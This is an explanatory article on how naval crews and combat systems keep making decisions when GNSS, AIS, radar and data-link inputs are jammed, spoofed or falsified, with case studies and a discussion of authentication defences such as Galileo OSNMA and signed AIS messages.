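# Maritime cognitive resilience: naval decisions under falsified data, cyberattack and tampered algorithms

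## What naval decisions depend on and what resilience means

Maritime cognitive resilience is the ability of a navy's people and machines to keep making usable decisions when an opponent falsifies their sensor data, attacks their networks or tampers with the software that interprets what they receive. Published doctrine does not seem to give the phrase a settled meaning, and it works better as a description than as a technical term. Officers in a modern warship's operations room work mostly from symbols on a display rather than from what they can see through a window. Several sensors, radio links, databases and programs contribute to each symbol before anyone looks at it.

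### From radar return to order

The main equipment in this work is the combat management system, which links a ship's sensors, operators and weapons. Ponsford (2018), in *Role of cognition in a future naval combat management system*, a report for Canada's defence research agency, calls it a "cognitive aid". A US Navy specification for combat system manuals, *MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)*, divides the system's work into detection and entry, then tracking and identification, and finally evaluating threats and pairing them with weapons. Following one unknown contact through these stages shows what each stage needs.

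Suppose a frigate's radar picks up an echo 12 nautical miles away. The radar measures the contact's range and direction from the ship, which is enough to steer clear of it. To put the contact on a chart or report its position to another ship, the system also needs the frigate's own heading and position. A gyrocompass supplies the heading, and global navigation satellite systems (GNSS), such as GPS and Galileo, usually supply the position. They also supply time. The contact's charted position is the frigate's position plus the measured offset, so an error in the frigate's position moves every radar contact on the chart by the same distance in the same direction. The displacement caused by a heading error grows with range, and an error of one degree moves this contact by nearly 400 metres. Civilian systems also depend on these inputs. *NavEYE* (2026) describes a navigation aid that combines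 radar, GNSS, a gyrocompass, a camera and ships' own radio reports. The aid centres its electronic chart on the vessel's GNSS position.

A single echo gives little information, so software joins successive echoes into a track, the system's running estimate of one object's position, motion and identity. The software subtracts the frigate's own movement and predicts where the next echo should appear, using a model of how ships and aircraft usually move. Under the Navy specification, a track can also arrive from another unit over a data link. The tracks that ships and headquarters use in common form the shared picture. Two ships can merge their measurements only if they agree on where each ship was and when, and GNSS commonly supplies both position and time.

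Some forces depend heavily on data links between ships. The National Research Council's *Network-Centric Naval Forces* (2000) describes the US Navy's cooperative engagement capability, which connects ships' sensors at the level of individual radar returns. A ship can therefore launch a weapon at a target its own sensors cannot detect, relying entirely on evidence from the link.

The frigate's crew still do not know what the contact is. Many merchant ships broadcast their identity, position, course and speed by radio through the Automatic Identification System (AIS). If an AIS report matches the radar track, the software attaches the reported name to it. The match confirms that something is there and moving as reported, but the name is still only what the sender claims. Military crews can also interrogate the contact's transponder, or intercept its radar emissions and compare them with a stored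 library of known emitters. A wrong entry in that library produces a wrong identity even when every sensor is working properly. The course notes in the Federation of American Scientists' *Division Officer Training*, an older US Navy text, list fourteen sources of information for a ship's combat information centre. Only five are the ship's own sensing: radar, sonar, transponder interrogation, electronic intercept and the human eye. The rest include messages, intelligence reports, charts, logs and operation orders.

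Threat assessment starts by calculating when a contact will be closest to the frigate and how far away it will be then. If p is the contact's position relative to the frigate and v its relative velocity, the time to closest approach is t = −(p·v)/|v|², and the distance at that moment is |p + vt|. A contact 12 miles off and closing head-on at 24 knots arrives in half an hour. *NavEYE* grades collision risk from these same two quantities. A false GNSS position doesn't affect p if the frigate's own radar measured it. But when p comes from an AIS report or from another ship, the computer has to subtract the frigate's position from the reported one, so p includes the full GNSS error.

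The geometry of an encounter does not reveal a vessel's intent. *Fighting with Data* (Pfaff, 2026), a US Army War College monograph, borrows a distinction from the economists John Kay and Mervyn King between puzzles, which have a right answer that more data can help to find, and mysteries, which more data may never settle. Matching an intercepted signal to a known emitter is a puzzle, but whether the vessel that sent it means to attack is a mystery that the commander has to judge.

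At this point a decision support system, software that turns data into assessments or recommendations for a human decision-maker, may rank the contact against others and propose a warning, a turn or a weapon. Machine learning is also moving into the earlier stages. In the naval architects' institution RINA's *Building in better cyber resilience*, Alex Field of Pole Star Defense, a vessel-tracking company with an interest in the matter, reports growing use of AI to correlate tracks from different sensors. The officer who gives the order has seen almost none of the raw data, so a jammed receiver, a spoofed position or an altered model several steps earlier can influence the order.

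Bad data can affect more of a ship than its weapons. *Cyber Resilience for Navy Tactical Platforms* (Hershey, Daniel and Miller, 2019), from the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory (APL), describes an accident off Cape Charles, Virginia, in September 1997. A crew member of a US warship typed a zero into a database field. The software tried to divide by it, the machines on the network went down, and the ship lost propulsion. Nothing between the database and the engines stopped the error from spreading, and no attacker was involved.

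### Cognition as a property of the whole system

"Cognitive" here covers people and machines together. Pfaff argues that AI in military command not only speeds up staff work but also redistributes thinking across people, data, models and interfaces, so that knowledge comes from their interaction and no one person holds all of it. He gives the example of a certified pilot, who knows how to fly but still needs a checklist to carry part of the mental load. On the frigate, the emitter library and the tracking software also carry part of that load, so an opponent who corrupts either one impairs the thinking that the crew and machines do together, without any contact with the crew.

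Pfaff proposes to judge such an arrangement by its fit with the environment in which it has to work, and offers three measures.

- **Representational fit** concerns the picture. Does it match the surroundings at a useful level of detail, bring out anomalies and show its own uncertainty?
- **Inferential fit** concerns the explanations that people and software build on the picture: whether they account for the evidence, agree with one another and with what the staff already know, and reduce doubt enough to justify acting.
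- **Output and adaptability fit** concerns the quality of the decisions, and whether the system learns from their results and can reopen a question it had closed.

For the unknown contact, these amount to whether the track shows the vessel's actual position, whether "fishing boat off its usual grounds" explains the track better than "attack craft", and whether the crew will revise that view when the vessel turns towards them.

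Pfaff writes about army command posts and targeting, though he expects many of his findings to apply to other decision-support systems. His measures are proposals, and he concedes that some are subjective, since how useful a hypothesis is for action depends on how much risk the commander will accept. A careful forgery can support an explanation that is plausible and coherent but wrong, so a good score for inference is only as reliable as the evidence that the underlying picture is true.

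### Resilience and its neighbours

Resilience is the ability to keep essential functions going during an attack and to restore the rest afterwards. The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines *information system resilience* by the same two abilities. A system must keep operating under stress, "even if in a degraded or debilitated state", while maintaining its essential capabilities, and it must recover within a time that suits the mission.

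That time limit matters because, as *A Survey on Cyber-Resilience Approaches for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2023) points out, a system with unlimited time and resources will eventually recover from any failure. Without a limit, every system would count as resilient. The survey prefers a stricter definition, in which the crucial functions stay fully correct during the attack and the others return to normal within a limit on time and resources set in advance. The requirement of correctness is important when data are false. Under this definition, a navigation display that runs without interruption but shows the ship two miles from its true position has failed, even though it stayed available.

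In *Fundamental Concepts of Cyber Resilience*, Linkov and Kott (2018) distinguish resilience from robustness by comparing two systems, A and B, that perform equally well until both suffer the same unexpected attack. If A performs better than B immediately afterward, A is more robust. If the attack damages them equally but A has recovered more after a given period, A is more resilient. A perfectly robust system would perform just as well under disturbance as without it. In practice the two properties depend on each other, because a system with little robustness often fails and cannot recover.

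Linkov and Kott focus almost entirely on recovery, whereas NIST also includes how the system performs during the attack. NIST's version is better for warships, because a combat system that recovers an hour after a missile arrives is too late to stop it. The terminology remains unsettled. Participants in a 2017 NATO workshop, reported in *Approaches to Enhancing Cyber Resilience* (2018), complained that people conflate resilience with risk and robustness, and admitted that no one had yet explained well exactly how the three are technically related.

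Security here means keeping attackers out, while resilience planning assumes that some will get in. *Next Generation Resilient Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) notes that medicine and psychology use "resilience" for recovery from trauma or crisis. A navy wants sailors who are resilient in that sense too, but composure does not correct a false track or stop a crew from carrying out a mistaken order.

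### The interval between t0 and t1

Hershey and colleagues at APL define resilience using a timeline. The ship's systems run at full function until t0, when a cyberattack hits and performance drops. A resilient system restores its threshold function, the minimum needed for the mission to continue, and works at that level until full capability returns at t1. Designers and crews try to keep the time between t0 and t1 as short as possible.

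Someone has to set the threshold. The APL engineers suggest imagining that something very bad has happened to the ship two years after it enters service, and asking whether it could get back to port, whether it could still fight, and whether its crew could restore it to full capability. They rank ship safety first, then self-protection, mission-specific functions and, last, conveniences. They propose, as a reasonable standard, enough sensors, indications and control to manoeuvre the ship without exposing it further to enemy fire. They acknowledge that engineers agree on little here and that few standards or requirements exist.

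Their model is physical damage control. In August 1943 a mine blew the stern off the destroyer USS *Abner Read* near the Aleutian island of Kiska. The rest of the ship stayed afloat, was towed to Adak and rejoined the war four months later. Her designers had probably never been required to plan for the loss of the stern, but they had assumed unspecified calamities and built in watertight compartments and duplicate power supplies.

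Kott and Linkov (2021), in *To Improve Cyber Resilience, Measure It*, measure resilience as the area under a curve of this kind. They integrate F(t), the share of function that the system retains at time t, over the mission time Tm, and a larger area means greater resilience. The measure is simple and allows comparisons, but because it averages over the mission, a system can score well despite a fatal gap in function. Take a ten-hour mission in which one ship's air defence fails completely for six minutes, and another's runs at 80 per cent throughout. The first scores 99 per cent of the possible area and the second 80, even though only the first was ever without air defence. Kott and Linkov observe that a missile defence system may have only a few seconds to react and recover. The measure therefore needs to be paired with a minimum level of function, which the APL threshold provides.

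Falsified data make t0 hard to detect. Everybody aboard knows when a network crashes, but when a reported position drifts slowly away from the truth, the screens look normal, and a curve drawn from the system's own indications would stay flat while its real performance fell. An intruder may also be in the system well before any effect appears. NIST warns that months or years can pass between an adversary's entry into a system and its discovery, and that in the worst case nobody ever discovers it. A crew can begin to respond only when they notice the problem, and by then they may have acted on false data for some time.

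### Cognitive warfare, data warfare and seapower

Cognitive warfare is a different subject, despite the similar name. *Cognitive Warfare* (Rushing, Hersch and Xu, 2026) defines it as a sustained contest over human decision-making, and defines its attacks as operations that target human minds to manipulate perceptions and beliefs. The paper also uses the term "cognitive resilience", but for a capability that makes people harder to manipulate, through critical thinking and awareness of an adversary's techniques. The vocabulary is not yet settled, and the 2026 National Defense Authorization Act, the annual US defence policy law, directs the Department of War to define cognitive warfare. A response to that mandate, Small Wars Journal's *Defining Cognitive Warfare* (2026), distinguishes it from cyber operations by target. Cyber operations target networks and systems and can succeed without affecting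 anyone's judgement, while a cognitive attack can impair decisions without touching a network.

Attacks on data and attacks on human judgement overlap, because a false track that makes a captain hesitate also disrupts a human decision. They still need different remedies. Teaching officers to recognise propaganda does not help them spot a false radar track, which someone has to check against what is actually there.

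The US Navy's interest in this subject came under the term "data warfare", which the Naval Studies Board of the US National Academies examined in 2018. It covered three topics: data integrity, including whether mission-critical data are unaltered and available when needed; data analytics, including AI in critical decisions; and resilient connectivity. A committee then held two workshops in early 2019 to learn how commercial firms, universities and other sectors handle similar problems. Only the Department of Defense and its contractors may read the full report, so the public record includes the committee's framing of the problem but not its findings. The committee treated data integrity, analysis and communications as one problem, much as they are in the example of the frigate's contact, and the stated aim was to make decisions faster and more flexibly than an adversary.

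Ferazza and Mersinas make a larger claim in *From Sea Control to Systems Resilience*, a 2026 article in the journal of the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank. Ferazza is a lieutenant in the Italian Navy and a doctoral candidate at Royal Holloway, University of London, where Mersinas also works. They argue that the classical principles of seapower persist, but that command of the sea, traditionally the freedom to use it and to deny it to an enemy, now includes the information domain. In a related paper on Chinese state-sponsored operations, *New Naval Strategy, Not Cyberwar*, they argue that high-grade access to maritime systems is too valuable to use up on peacetime signalling, and they link the pattern of operations to a Chinese doctrine that emphasises mapping systems and taking up positions in advance. If they are right, the absence of visible attacks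 in peacetime is weak evidence that networks are uncompromised.

### A ship that shuts everything down

The frigate is now escorting a merchant ship through a strait. Its operators suspect the GNSS receiver, the AIS feed, the data link and the program that classifies contacts, but cannot tell which of them, if any, an attacker has corrupted. The captain orders all four switched off, and therefore also the combat management system, which draws on all of them.

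The ship is now about as secure as it can be, because false data cannot get in and an intruder can control very little. It can probably find its way home with a magnetic compass, paper charts and lookouts, so it passes the first of the APL questions. Unless it has self-defence equipment that works without the combat management system, it fails the second, and the merchant ship has lost its escort. In harbour the same order might have done no harm, because the threshold there is much lower.

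In NIST's terms, a system is "securely resilient" if it preserves a secure state despite disruption, including while it passes between normal and degraded modes. The frigate would come close to this if her crew could disconnect the suspect inputs and keep a trusted radar and close-in defences running on their own. A system is "resilient otherwise" if it operates through the disruption with only partial security, or none. This would be the case if the captain kept the doubtful data link because it carries the only warning of aircraft beyond the horizon, and treated every track from it as unconfirmed. Keeping the link leaves a possible route open to the attacker, but it may still be the better decision if the ship cannot protect the convoy without the link and the crew have some means of checking what comes over it.

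## Missing, mistaken and deceptive data

The captain switched off all four feeds because the crew could not tell what was wrong with any of them. It would have helped to know whether the data were missing, wrong by accident, or falsified by an opponent. Engineers call it a loss of availability when data do not arrive, and a loss of integrity when data have been altered or no longer match their source, whether through a fault or an attack.

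Missing, mistaken and deceptive data call for different responses. If the position feed stops, the crew need a substitute and a way of working with older or coarser information. If the gyrocompass develops a fault, they can measure the error and subtract it, because a compass that reads two degrees high in the morning will probably still read two degrees high in the afternoon. An opponent who falsifies data can change the error as soon as the crew learn to correct it, and can save the largest error for when it will do the most harm. The crew also have to ask what else the opponent has gained access to and what the false data are meant to make them do.

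Missing data are usually easy to notice. A ship's AIS transmitter sends a report every two seconds to three minutes, depending on the ship's class and speed (Raymaker, Von Brock and colleagues, 2026, *She Spoofed Sea Ships by the Sea Shore*), so a receiver needs only a clock to detect a late report. A false report can arrive on time and in the right format, so somebody has to compare it with a separate, accurate source to find the error.

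Missing data sometimes go unnoticed. A ship that never turns on its AIS leaves no gap to notice. UKMTO, the British office that relays warnings to merchant ships, cautions in its *Voluntary Reporting Area Overview* (2026) that its map of traffic in the Strait of Hormuz omits vessels that sail without transmitting. Tracking software can also hide a loss of data for a while by moving a ship's symbol along its last known course. Some false data, on the other hand, are obviously wrong, such as a track that shows a tanker crossing an airport.

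Accidents and attacks are harder to tell apart. Severe geomagnetic storms shift satellite positions by tens of metres, and signals reflected off nearby structures can shift them by a few hundred metres. Two ships using the same radio identity number look like one ship jumping between distant places. Raymaker and colleagues found that these shared numbers caused most of the false alarms they investigated in Hamburg. Crude spoofing produces errors of kilometres, much larger than those from natural causes, but a careful opponent can keep the error small enough to look accidental.

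### How false data reach the display

A GNSS receiver finds its position by timing signals from satellites. It multiplies each signal's travel time by the speed of light to get the distance to the satellite that sent it, and with four distances it can solve for its three coordinates and the error in its own clock. A timing error of one microsecond changes a distance by 300 metres. The satellites are about 20,000 kilometres away and their signals arrive very weak, so a much nearer transmitter can drown them out, which is called jamming. The receiver loses its fix, and the operator sees an alarm, a blank or a position that has stopped updating.

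Spoofing replaces real satellite signals with counterfeits. A spoofer imitates all the satellites at once from a single antenna, explains Todd Humphreys, an aerospace engineer who built the first publicly acknowledged civilian spoofer in 2008, in Scientific American's *Why ships in the Strait of Hormuz can’t trust their navigation screens*. Because the counterfeit signals travel together, the differences between their arrival times are the same everywhere within range. In the simplest case, every receiver that locks onto them computes the same false position, regardless of its true location. That would explain why more than 100 cargo ships seemed to jump to Beirut airport in April 2024, an episode mentioned in Lloyd's List's *War zone GNSS interference surges across the Middle East Gulf*.

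Jamming often helps spoofing succeed. Ramsey Faragher, chief executive of the Royal Institute of Navigation, told Yachting Monthly that in heavily affected areas strong noise first hides the true satellite signals. The receiver then searches again and uses a stronger counterfeit signal, because most current designs do not check whether a signal is genuine. A crew might therefore see their position disappear briefly and return, and relax even though the new position is false. There may be no alarm. The Mission to Seafarers' *Prepare for the unexpected* tells crews to look for a sudden jump in position or a chart that disagrees with the radar.

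Interference with GNSS has wide effects because so much equipment takes its position or time from it. In October 2025 the Joint Maritime Information Center (JMIC, 2025), which issues security advice to merchant ships in the Middle East, reported interference with electronic charts, radar plotting aids, AIS and distress radio, all of which were drawing on GNSS. UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory's *Hundreds of Ships in Middle East Struggle Against GNSS Interference* adds ships' clocks and radar timing to the list. A watchkeeper could easily mistake one false signal for several separate faults.

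AIS broadcasts whatever position the ship's GNSS receiver computes, so a working transmitter can still send a false one. Nearby crews then see the ship in the wrong place. A crew can also falsify its own report or use another ship's identity. Raymaker and colleagues describe the *Hyperion*, a sanctioned tanker whose AIS placed it inland near Vladivostok while other ships on the same route reported normal positions. A false track served the tanker better than switching AIS off, which would have drawn the attention of insurers and ports. Because the name in an AIS message is unverified, somebody can also invent a ship by transmitting messages in its name or feeding them to the networks that supply tracking sites. An operator near the reported position would see no radar echo under the ship's symbol, but an analyst on another continent would have no radar picture to compare it with.

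Radar does not depend on what a contact reports, but it can also mislead. It calculates range from the time an echo takes to return, using R = ct/2, where c is the speed of light and t is the delay. If a hostile transmitter copies the pulse and returns it ten microseconds late, the radar shows an object 1.5 kilometres beyond the transmitter. A cheap floating reflector can return as strong an echo as a ship, so the crew may misidentify it even though the radar shows its position correctly. In either case the operator sees an ordinary echo, and the software will track it if it moves plausibly from one sweep to the next.

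A data link usually delivers finished tracks, so the receiving crew cannot inspect the echoes behind them. An intruder who controls a terminal or holds its keys could send reports in a genuine unit's name. A genuine unit can also pass on a false track in good faith, or misplace a real contact because its own GNSS position is wrong. Encryption and authentication make it hard for an outsider to forge a report, but they do not catch honest mistakes, because the message is intact and comes from the right unit. The operator sees a normal symbol labelled with a friendly unit's name, perhaps in an area the operator's own sensors cannot reach.

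### How much interference there is

AIS rebroadcasts false positions, so old AIS messages record past spoofing. In September 2026, Raymaker and colleagues used such messages to publish the first global measurement of large-scale GPS spoofing at sea, covering more than 367,000 vessels from late November 2024 to early February 2025.

The researchers predicted each vessel's next position from its speed and heading, using a Kalman filter, a standard method for blending a prediction with each new measurement. They flagged a report if it lay more than 5 kilometres from the prediction, implied a speed above 60 knots or put the ship on land. An episode began once at least 70 per cent of the reports in a 30-minute window were flagged, and ended after two clean hours. They drew a line from the last good position before each episode to the first good one after it, and marked a zone where lines from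 different ships crossed in clusters. They attributed an anomaly that no other ship shared to a fault or to the crew's own falsification.

This produced 17,936 episodes on 2,663 vessels, totaling 31,328 hours, with a median length of 40 minutes. The episodes formed 31 zones. Thirteen matched previously documented spoofing in places such as the Black Sea, the Red Sea and the Strait of Hormuz. Another nine, including zones in the Baltic and the Gulf of Mexico, had no earlier public record but showed patterns that real ships could hardly produce. The evidence for spoofing in the remaining nine is only suggestive.

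The map of zones is more reliable than the count of affected ships. All 31 zones remained when the researchers varied the distance threshold from 2 to 10 kilometres, although the number of episodes changed by a third. In 22 busy ports with no reported spoofing, the method flagged a median of under 0.1 per cent of vessels. But the number of ships affected depends heavily on the definition. In the Gulf of Mexico on 31 December 2024, it was 13 under the strict rule and 1,196 if a single odd report was enough to count a ship. The researchers also had no independent record of the ships' true positions, and those who graded the evidence for each zone knew which zone they were grading.

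They call their totals a lower bound, because the method misses small displacements, short episodes and attacks on a single ship. If a false position drifts away from the true one at two knots, it is four nautical miles (more than 7 kilometres) off after two hours. Yet every report may be within 5 kilometres of its predicted position, because the filter follows the drift. A survey of this design will not find such gradual attacks, which are more worrying for a warship than a false position that suddenly jumps to an airport.

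In May 2025 the container ship *MSC Antonia* ran aground in the Red Sea after its reported track had shifted onto a false straight line. Raymaker and colleagues found that other ships' false tracks in January had followed the same line, at latitudes that matched to five decimal places of a degree, or about a metre. Such a close match is unlikely to be a coincidence, so the same transmitter, or at least the same settings, had probably been in use there for months.

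They also found a persistent zone in the Strait of Hormuz more than a year before the United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. In the first days of the war, Lloyd's List counted 655 affected cargo ships and 1,735 events, most lasting three to four hours. Daily incidents rose from 350 to 672 by 2 March. Inside GNSS's *GNSS Interference Complicates Navigation as Hormuz Shipping Disruption Deepens* put the number of ships at roughly 1,100, and on 10 March JMIC (2026) reported more than 600 disruption events in 24 hours. By August UKMTO was receiving fewer reports of interference than at the March peak and judged physical attack the greater concern. JMIC still described the interference as recurring in September, and on 12 November said it had increased in the Gulf.

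The largest daily figure, up to 1,000 ships with jammed navigation systems, is also the least documented. It appears, with no method given, in a photo caption in Harding (2026), *Ship captains told to refresh navigation skills as Iran steps up jamming*, an article in The National of 17 November. It could be right for the whole region, where hundreds of ships were lying at anchor, but not for ships passing through the strait, which had about 138 transits a day even in 2025 and far fewer during the war. The figures don't form a trend, because some count ships, others count events, and others depend on crews choosing to report. They do establish that interference was affecting hundreds of ships in March and was still occurring in November.

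Specialists disagree about who is responsible for the spoofing. Humphreys told Scientific American he was "quite certain" that it was Iran, while Faragher told Lloyd's List that the likeliest source was neighbouring states defending themselves against Iranian drones. Humphreys's own laboratory thinks both sides are probably involved. If Faragher is right, many ships received deliberately falsified data that was not aimed at them. The navigator's problem is the same either way, but a warship's captain could make a serious mistake by treating a neighbouring state's drone defence as the start of an attack on the ship.

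The worst effect for merchant crews was that they could not rely on AIS to show where other ships were. Humphreys points out that an experienced crew soon notices that its own position is false and can steer by radar and by eye. But every other ship's AIS is also broadcasting false positions, the channel is 21 miles wide at its narrowest, and the vessels in it need kilometres to stop.

### The tanker that ran the blockade

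On Sunday 22 November 2026, MarineTraffic and some other tracking sites showed an Iranian supertanker called the *Khat Shekan*, apparently leaving the Gulf with crude oil for China. Euronews' *Tracking site says Iranian tanker reportedly sailing through Strait of Hormuz* (2026) reported the same day that, according to one tracker, no such ship existed. By Monday its signals placed it beyond the US warships, which would have made it the first to get past them since Washington reimposed its blockade in July.

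The evidence that the tanker was fake is strong. gCaptain's *Fake Iran Tanker Highlights Uncertainty Around Hormuz Traffic* (2026), a Bloomberg story, reports that the ship had no International Maritime Organization number, which a vessel keeps for its whole working life. Its radio identity number matched no entry in the organisation's database. It had no recorded voyages before that Sunday, and several other tracking services had no trace of it. Its name means "Line Breaker". MarineTraffic itself concluded that the track was AIS spoofing.

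A blockade commander could infer from the track alone that somebody had got messages in this name into at least some tracking networks. The missing records would show that the identity was almost certainly invented, but not that the sea at that position was empty. Tankers carrying Iranian oil had sailed under the identities of scrapped ships before the war, so a real tanker might have been there under a made-up name. Alternatively, a tanker might have been slipping out elsewhere while the phantom drew attention away.

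The value of the AIS track as evidence depends on the probability of seeing such a track if a tanker is escaping, divided by the probability of seeing it if none is. Multiplying the prior odds of an escape by this ratio gives the new odds. A real blockade runner has good reason to keep its transmitter off, so the first probability is small. The second depends on how often people fabricate tankers, and it rises with each fabrication discovered. Discovering one phantom tanker therefore weakens AIS as evidence about the next contact, even if that contact is real.

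A commander with ships or aircraft nearby could settle much of this by looking. A supertanker is more than 300 metres long and hard for a working radar to miss. If the search found nothing at the reported position, there could still be a second tanker elsewhere, and the commander would have to decide how many patrols to spare to look for it. The blockade does not rely on AIS. JMIC's *Blockade Enforcement* (2026) tells neutral ships to expect questioning, boarding and search, and to have port clearances, cargo papers and registration ready. gCaptain mentions no response by US forces to the phantom.

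US officers may not have been the track's intended audience. Raymaker and colleagues observe that people who falsify their ship's position want to mislead regulators and analysts who rely on distant receivers, and are rarely trying to fool anyone within sight of the ship. Analysts quoted in the Bloomberg story thought Tehran might be showing how much harder it could make it to monitor oil traffic. They were inferring the motive, and Iran's foreign ministry had not responded to the reporters when the story appeared. If the analysts are right, the track could succeed with oil traders and newspapers even if every US officer dismissed it at once.

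### The Battle of the Pips

In the last week of July 1943 a US force of battleships and cruisers was patrolling in fog off Kiska, the Aleutian island where the *Abner Read* would lose her stern three weeks later. Japanese troops held the island, and the Americans expected a convoy to reach the garrison. The battleship *Mississippi* picked up several radar contacts, or "pips", about 15 miles away, and other large ships reported them too. The force fired roughly a thousand heavy shells. Nobody fired back, and daylight showed no wreckage. The contacts had never appeared on the radars of the cruiser *San Francisco* or the destroyers.

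There was no enemy there, and nobody has established for certain what the radars detected. One explanation is that the echoes came from mountains on islands 100 miles or more away. A radar sends pulses at regular intervals and normally calculates distance as if each echo came from the latest pulse. At an illustrative rate of 1,000 pulses a second, an echo from beyond about 81 nautical miles returns after the next pulse has left, so the display shows the object 81 miles too close. An island 96 miles away would appear to be 15 miles away. The historian Brian Garfield later favoured another explanation, large flocks of seabirds on the water.

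On either account, the radars received real echoes, and people misidentified them. The officers saw what they expected to see, and a real enemy there could have attacked first, so their decision to fire was defensible. The force then left to refuel and take on more ammunition, and on 28 July a Japanese squadron came in through the fog and evacuated about 5,000 men. The mistake helped Japan about as much as a deliberate decoy could have, but Japan had not planted one. When bad data leads to a harmful decision, a commander therefore cannot conclude from the harm alone that an opponent supplied the data.

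### Reflexive control

In the 1960s, Soviet theorists developed the idea of reflexive control, in which a planner gives an opponent information chosen so that the opponent freely makes the decision the planner wants. In *Russia's Drone Machinations*, Abbott lists disinformation, deception, overload, provocation and distraction among the methods of reflexive control. The planner needs a model of how the opponent decides. For example, if a frigate always turns away from suspected minefields, a believable mine report is enough to make it change course.

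Much of this is already part of ordinary military deception. Competent planners have long wanted an enemy's false belief to lead to an action that helps their own side, and US doctrine defines deception in terms of what the enemy does or fails to do as a result. If the mine report is false, calling it reflexive control adds little.

The idea is more useful when the information is true. An opponent can steer the crew's choice without telling them anything false, by laying real mines where the frigate will see them or by sending so many genuine contacts towards it that the crew run out of time. The idea also covers cases in which the deceiver benefits from disbelief. Suppose the phantom tanker had taught US officers to ignore ships that appeared only on AIS. A real tanker with poor papers might later have benefited, and checking whether each report was true would not have protected the officers,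 who had judged the phantom correctly.

The weakness of reflexive control theory is that it can explain almost any outcome. If the commander chases the phantom, one can say the opponent wanted a diversion, and if the commander ignores it, that the opponent wanted complacency. Showing reflexive control would require evidence that the opponent intended a particular decision before the commander made it. Abbott applies the theory to drones launched from tankers linked to Russia. She regards these flights as deliberate attempts to distort NATO's decisions, while many drone flights across land borders count as spillover from the war in Ukraine. The tanker flights may well have had that purpose, but they could also have been for reconnaissance, as most observers believe, and the flights alone do not show which decision Russia was trying to produce.

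The idea is most useful to a ship's captain as a reason to examine the crew's habits. An opponent can easily provoke a frigate that fires on any unidentified contact inside a fixed range, and can get close to one whose crew always dismiss contacts that only one sensor detects.

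## How a false input is detected

When a contact appears on only one sensor, the crew can test that sensor's data before they look for a second source. They can check whether a message comes from the sender it names, whether the radio signal has the strength and direction expected of a genuine one, and whether the reported movement is physically possible.

*Detecting and Defending Against Malicious Attacks to Ship Sensors* (Wright, 2024) points out that built-in equipment tests look for predefined failures, so a sensor that still works, but works badly, usually passes. In one of Wright's experiments, interference aimed at a heading sensor made a radar picture jitter and swing wildly, although the radar was not the target.

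### Authenticating a satellite's message

Authentication lets a receiver verify who produced a message and whether anyone has altered it since. The European satellite system Galileo has offered this free to all users since 24 July 2025, under the name Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA). Galileo satellites broadcast data about their orbits and clocks, which a receiver needs to calculate its position. OSNMA adds a short code computed from those data and a secret key. The satellites broadcast the key only after the code. The receiver stores the data and the code until the key arrives, then computes the code again and compares the result with the stored code.

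A forger could also broadcast a false key, so the receiver has to check the key. Galileo's operators generate a long chain of keys in advance by applying a one-way function repeatedly, and the satellites release the keys in reverse order. A receiver can check a new key by applying the function to it and arriving at an older key it already trusts, but a forger cannot work out the next key from the old ones. A digital signature authenticates the root of the chain.

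The European Union's *Galileo Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA) Service Definition Document (SDD)* (2025) requires a receiver to check at least 40 bits of authentication code for each set of data, so a forger who guesses has about one chance in a trillion. Once a key is public, anyone can use it to compute valid codes, so the receiver also needs its own roughly correct clock to reject data that arrive too late.

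OSNMA protects the contents of the message but not its arrival time, which the receiver uses to compute its position. An opponent can therefore produce a false position by capturing genuine signals and rebroadcasting them unchanged. The extra delay is the same for every satellite, so the receiver treats it as an error in its own clock and computes the position of the antenna that captured the signals. The EU document does not guarantee that a computed position is authentic, and it rules out safety-critical uses unless certified or otherwise approved systems supplement OSNMA.

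In *OSNMA*, Pirsiavash, Broumandan and Kennedy report testing a prototype in September 2023 at Jammertest, a Norwegian trial with live jamming and spoofing. The prototype raised an alert whenever the testers transmitted forged message data. When they jammed the receiver and then rebroadcast genuine signals, it marked as authentic the messages it could read, even though its position was false. All three work for Hexagon, which develops other anti-spoofing measures and so has an interest in finding OSNMA insufficient, but their result agrees with the EU's own description. The European Commission's *Observer* (2025) more optimistically describes OSNMA receivers as able to reject replayed signals. They can reject a slow replay by checking it against the receiver's clock, but a relay that takes only a few milliseconds can go undetected.

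Authentication can also be unavailable. The prototype authenticated 99.87 per cent of messages on a rooftop with a clear view of the sky, but fewer than 79 per cent among the tall buildings of downtown Calgary. A ship usually has a clear sky, but OSNMA data travel on only one frequency band, and jamming that band blocks them. The receiver then reports that it cannot verify the message, not that the message is forged. A crew who treated an unverified message as proof of spoofing would discard good positions whenever reception was poor.

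Galileo's next step is to authenticate the signal itself, using a method described in the European Commission presentation *Beyond OSNMA* (Fernandez-Hernandez, 2026). The receiver downloads encrypted samples of the expected signal in advance, then records a few hundredths of a second of the real one. When the satellites release the next OSNMA key, the receiver decrypts the samples and looks for a match in its recording. A match gives an authenticated distance to the satellite as well as authenticated data. The Commission expects to declare the first service in early 2027. Armed forces with access to Galileo's restricted governmental service can already authenticate both data and distance in real time. Merchant ships cannot, although *Celebrating one year of Galileo OSNMA* (European GNSS Service Centre, 2026) reports that Romania now requires Galileo-authenticated positioning in new patrol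 vessels.

### Signing AIS reports

AIS has no authentication. *Securing the Automatic Identification System (AIS)* (2021) estimates that one transmitter could send thousands of false messages a minute. The lighthouse authorities of the United Kingdom and Ireland propose adding digital signatures. The sender signs each message with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. The sender transmits the signature separately, immediately after the message, so older sets can keep using AIS as before. *Demonstrating the Broadcast of Authenticated AIS Messages Using VDES* (2026) reports a successful live broadcast in a busy radio environment.

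VDES, the VHF Data Exchange System, is a newer maritime radio system that includes AIS and has more capacity. *A Pragmatic Approach to VDES Authentication* considers both digital signatures and the delayed-key method that Galileo uses. Regulation is moving slowly. IALA, the international body for lighthouses and other aids to navigation, recommended in December 2022 that its members work towards making all their data verifiable. The International Maritime Organization (IMO) has drafted rules that would let ships carry VDES in place of AIS, with adoption planned for 2026, according to *Sub-Committee on Navigation, Communications and Search and Rescue (NCSR), 12th session* (2025). Those rules would permit the equipment without requiring signed messages.

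If ships had to sign their AIS reports, whoever invented the *Khat Shekan* would have needed a valid key. If they had no key, the missing signature would have exposed the phantom ship at once. But as long as most honest ships send unsigned reports, a missing signature is little evidence of a fake. Signing also doesn't help when the GNSS receiver is under attack, because the ship's AIS set would sign the false position and every signature check would succeed.

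### Strength, direction and the transmitter's flaws

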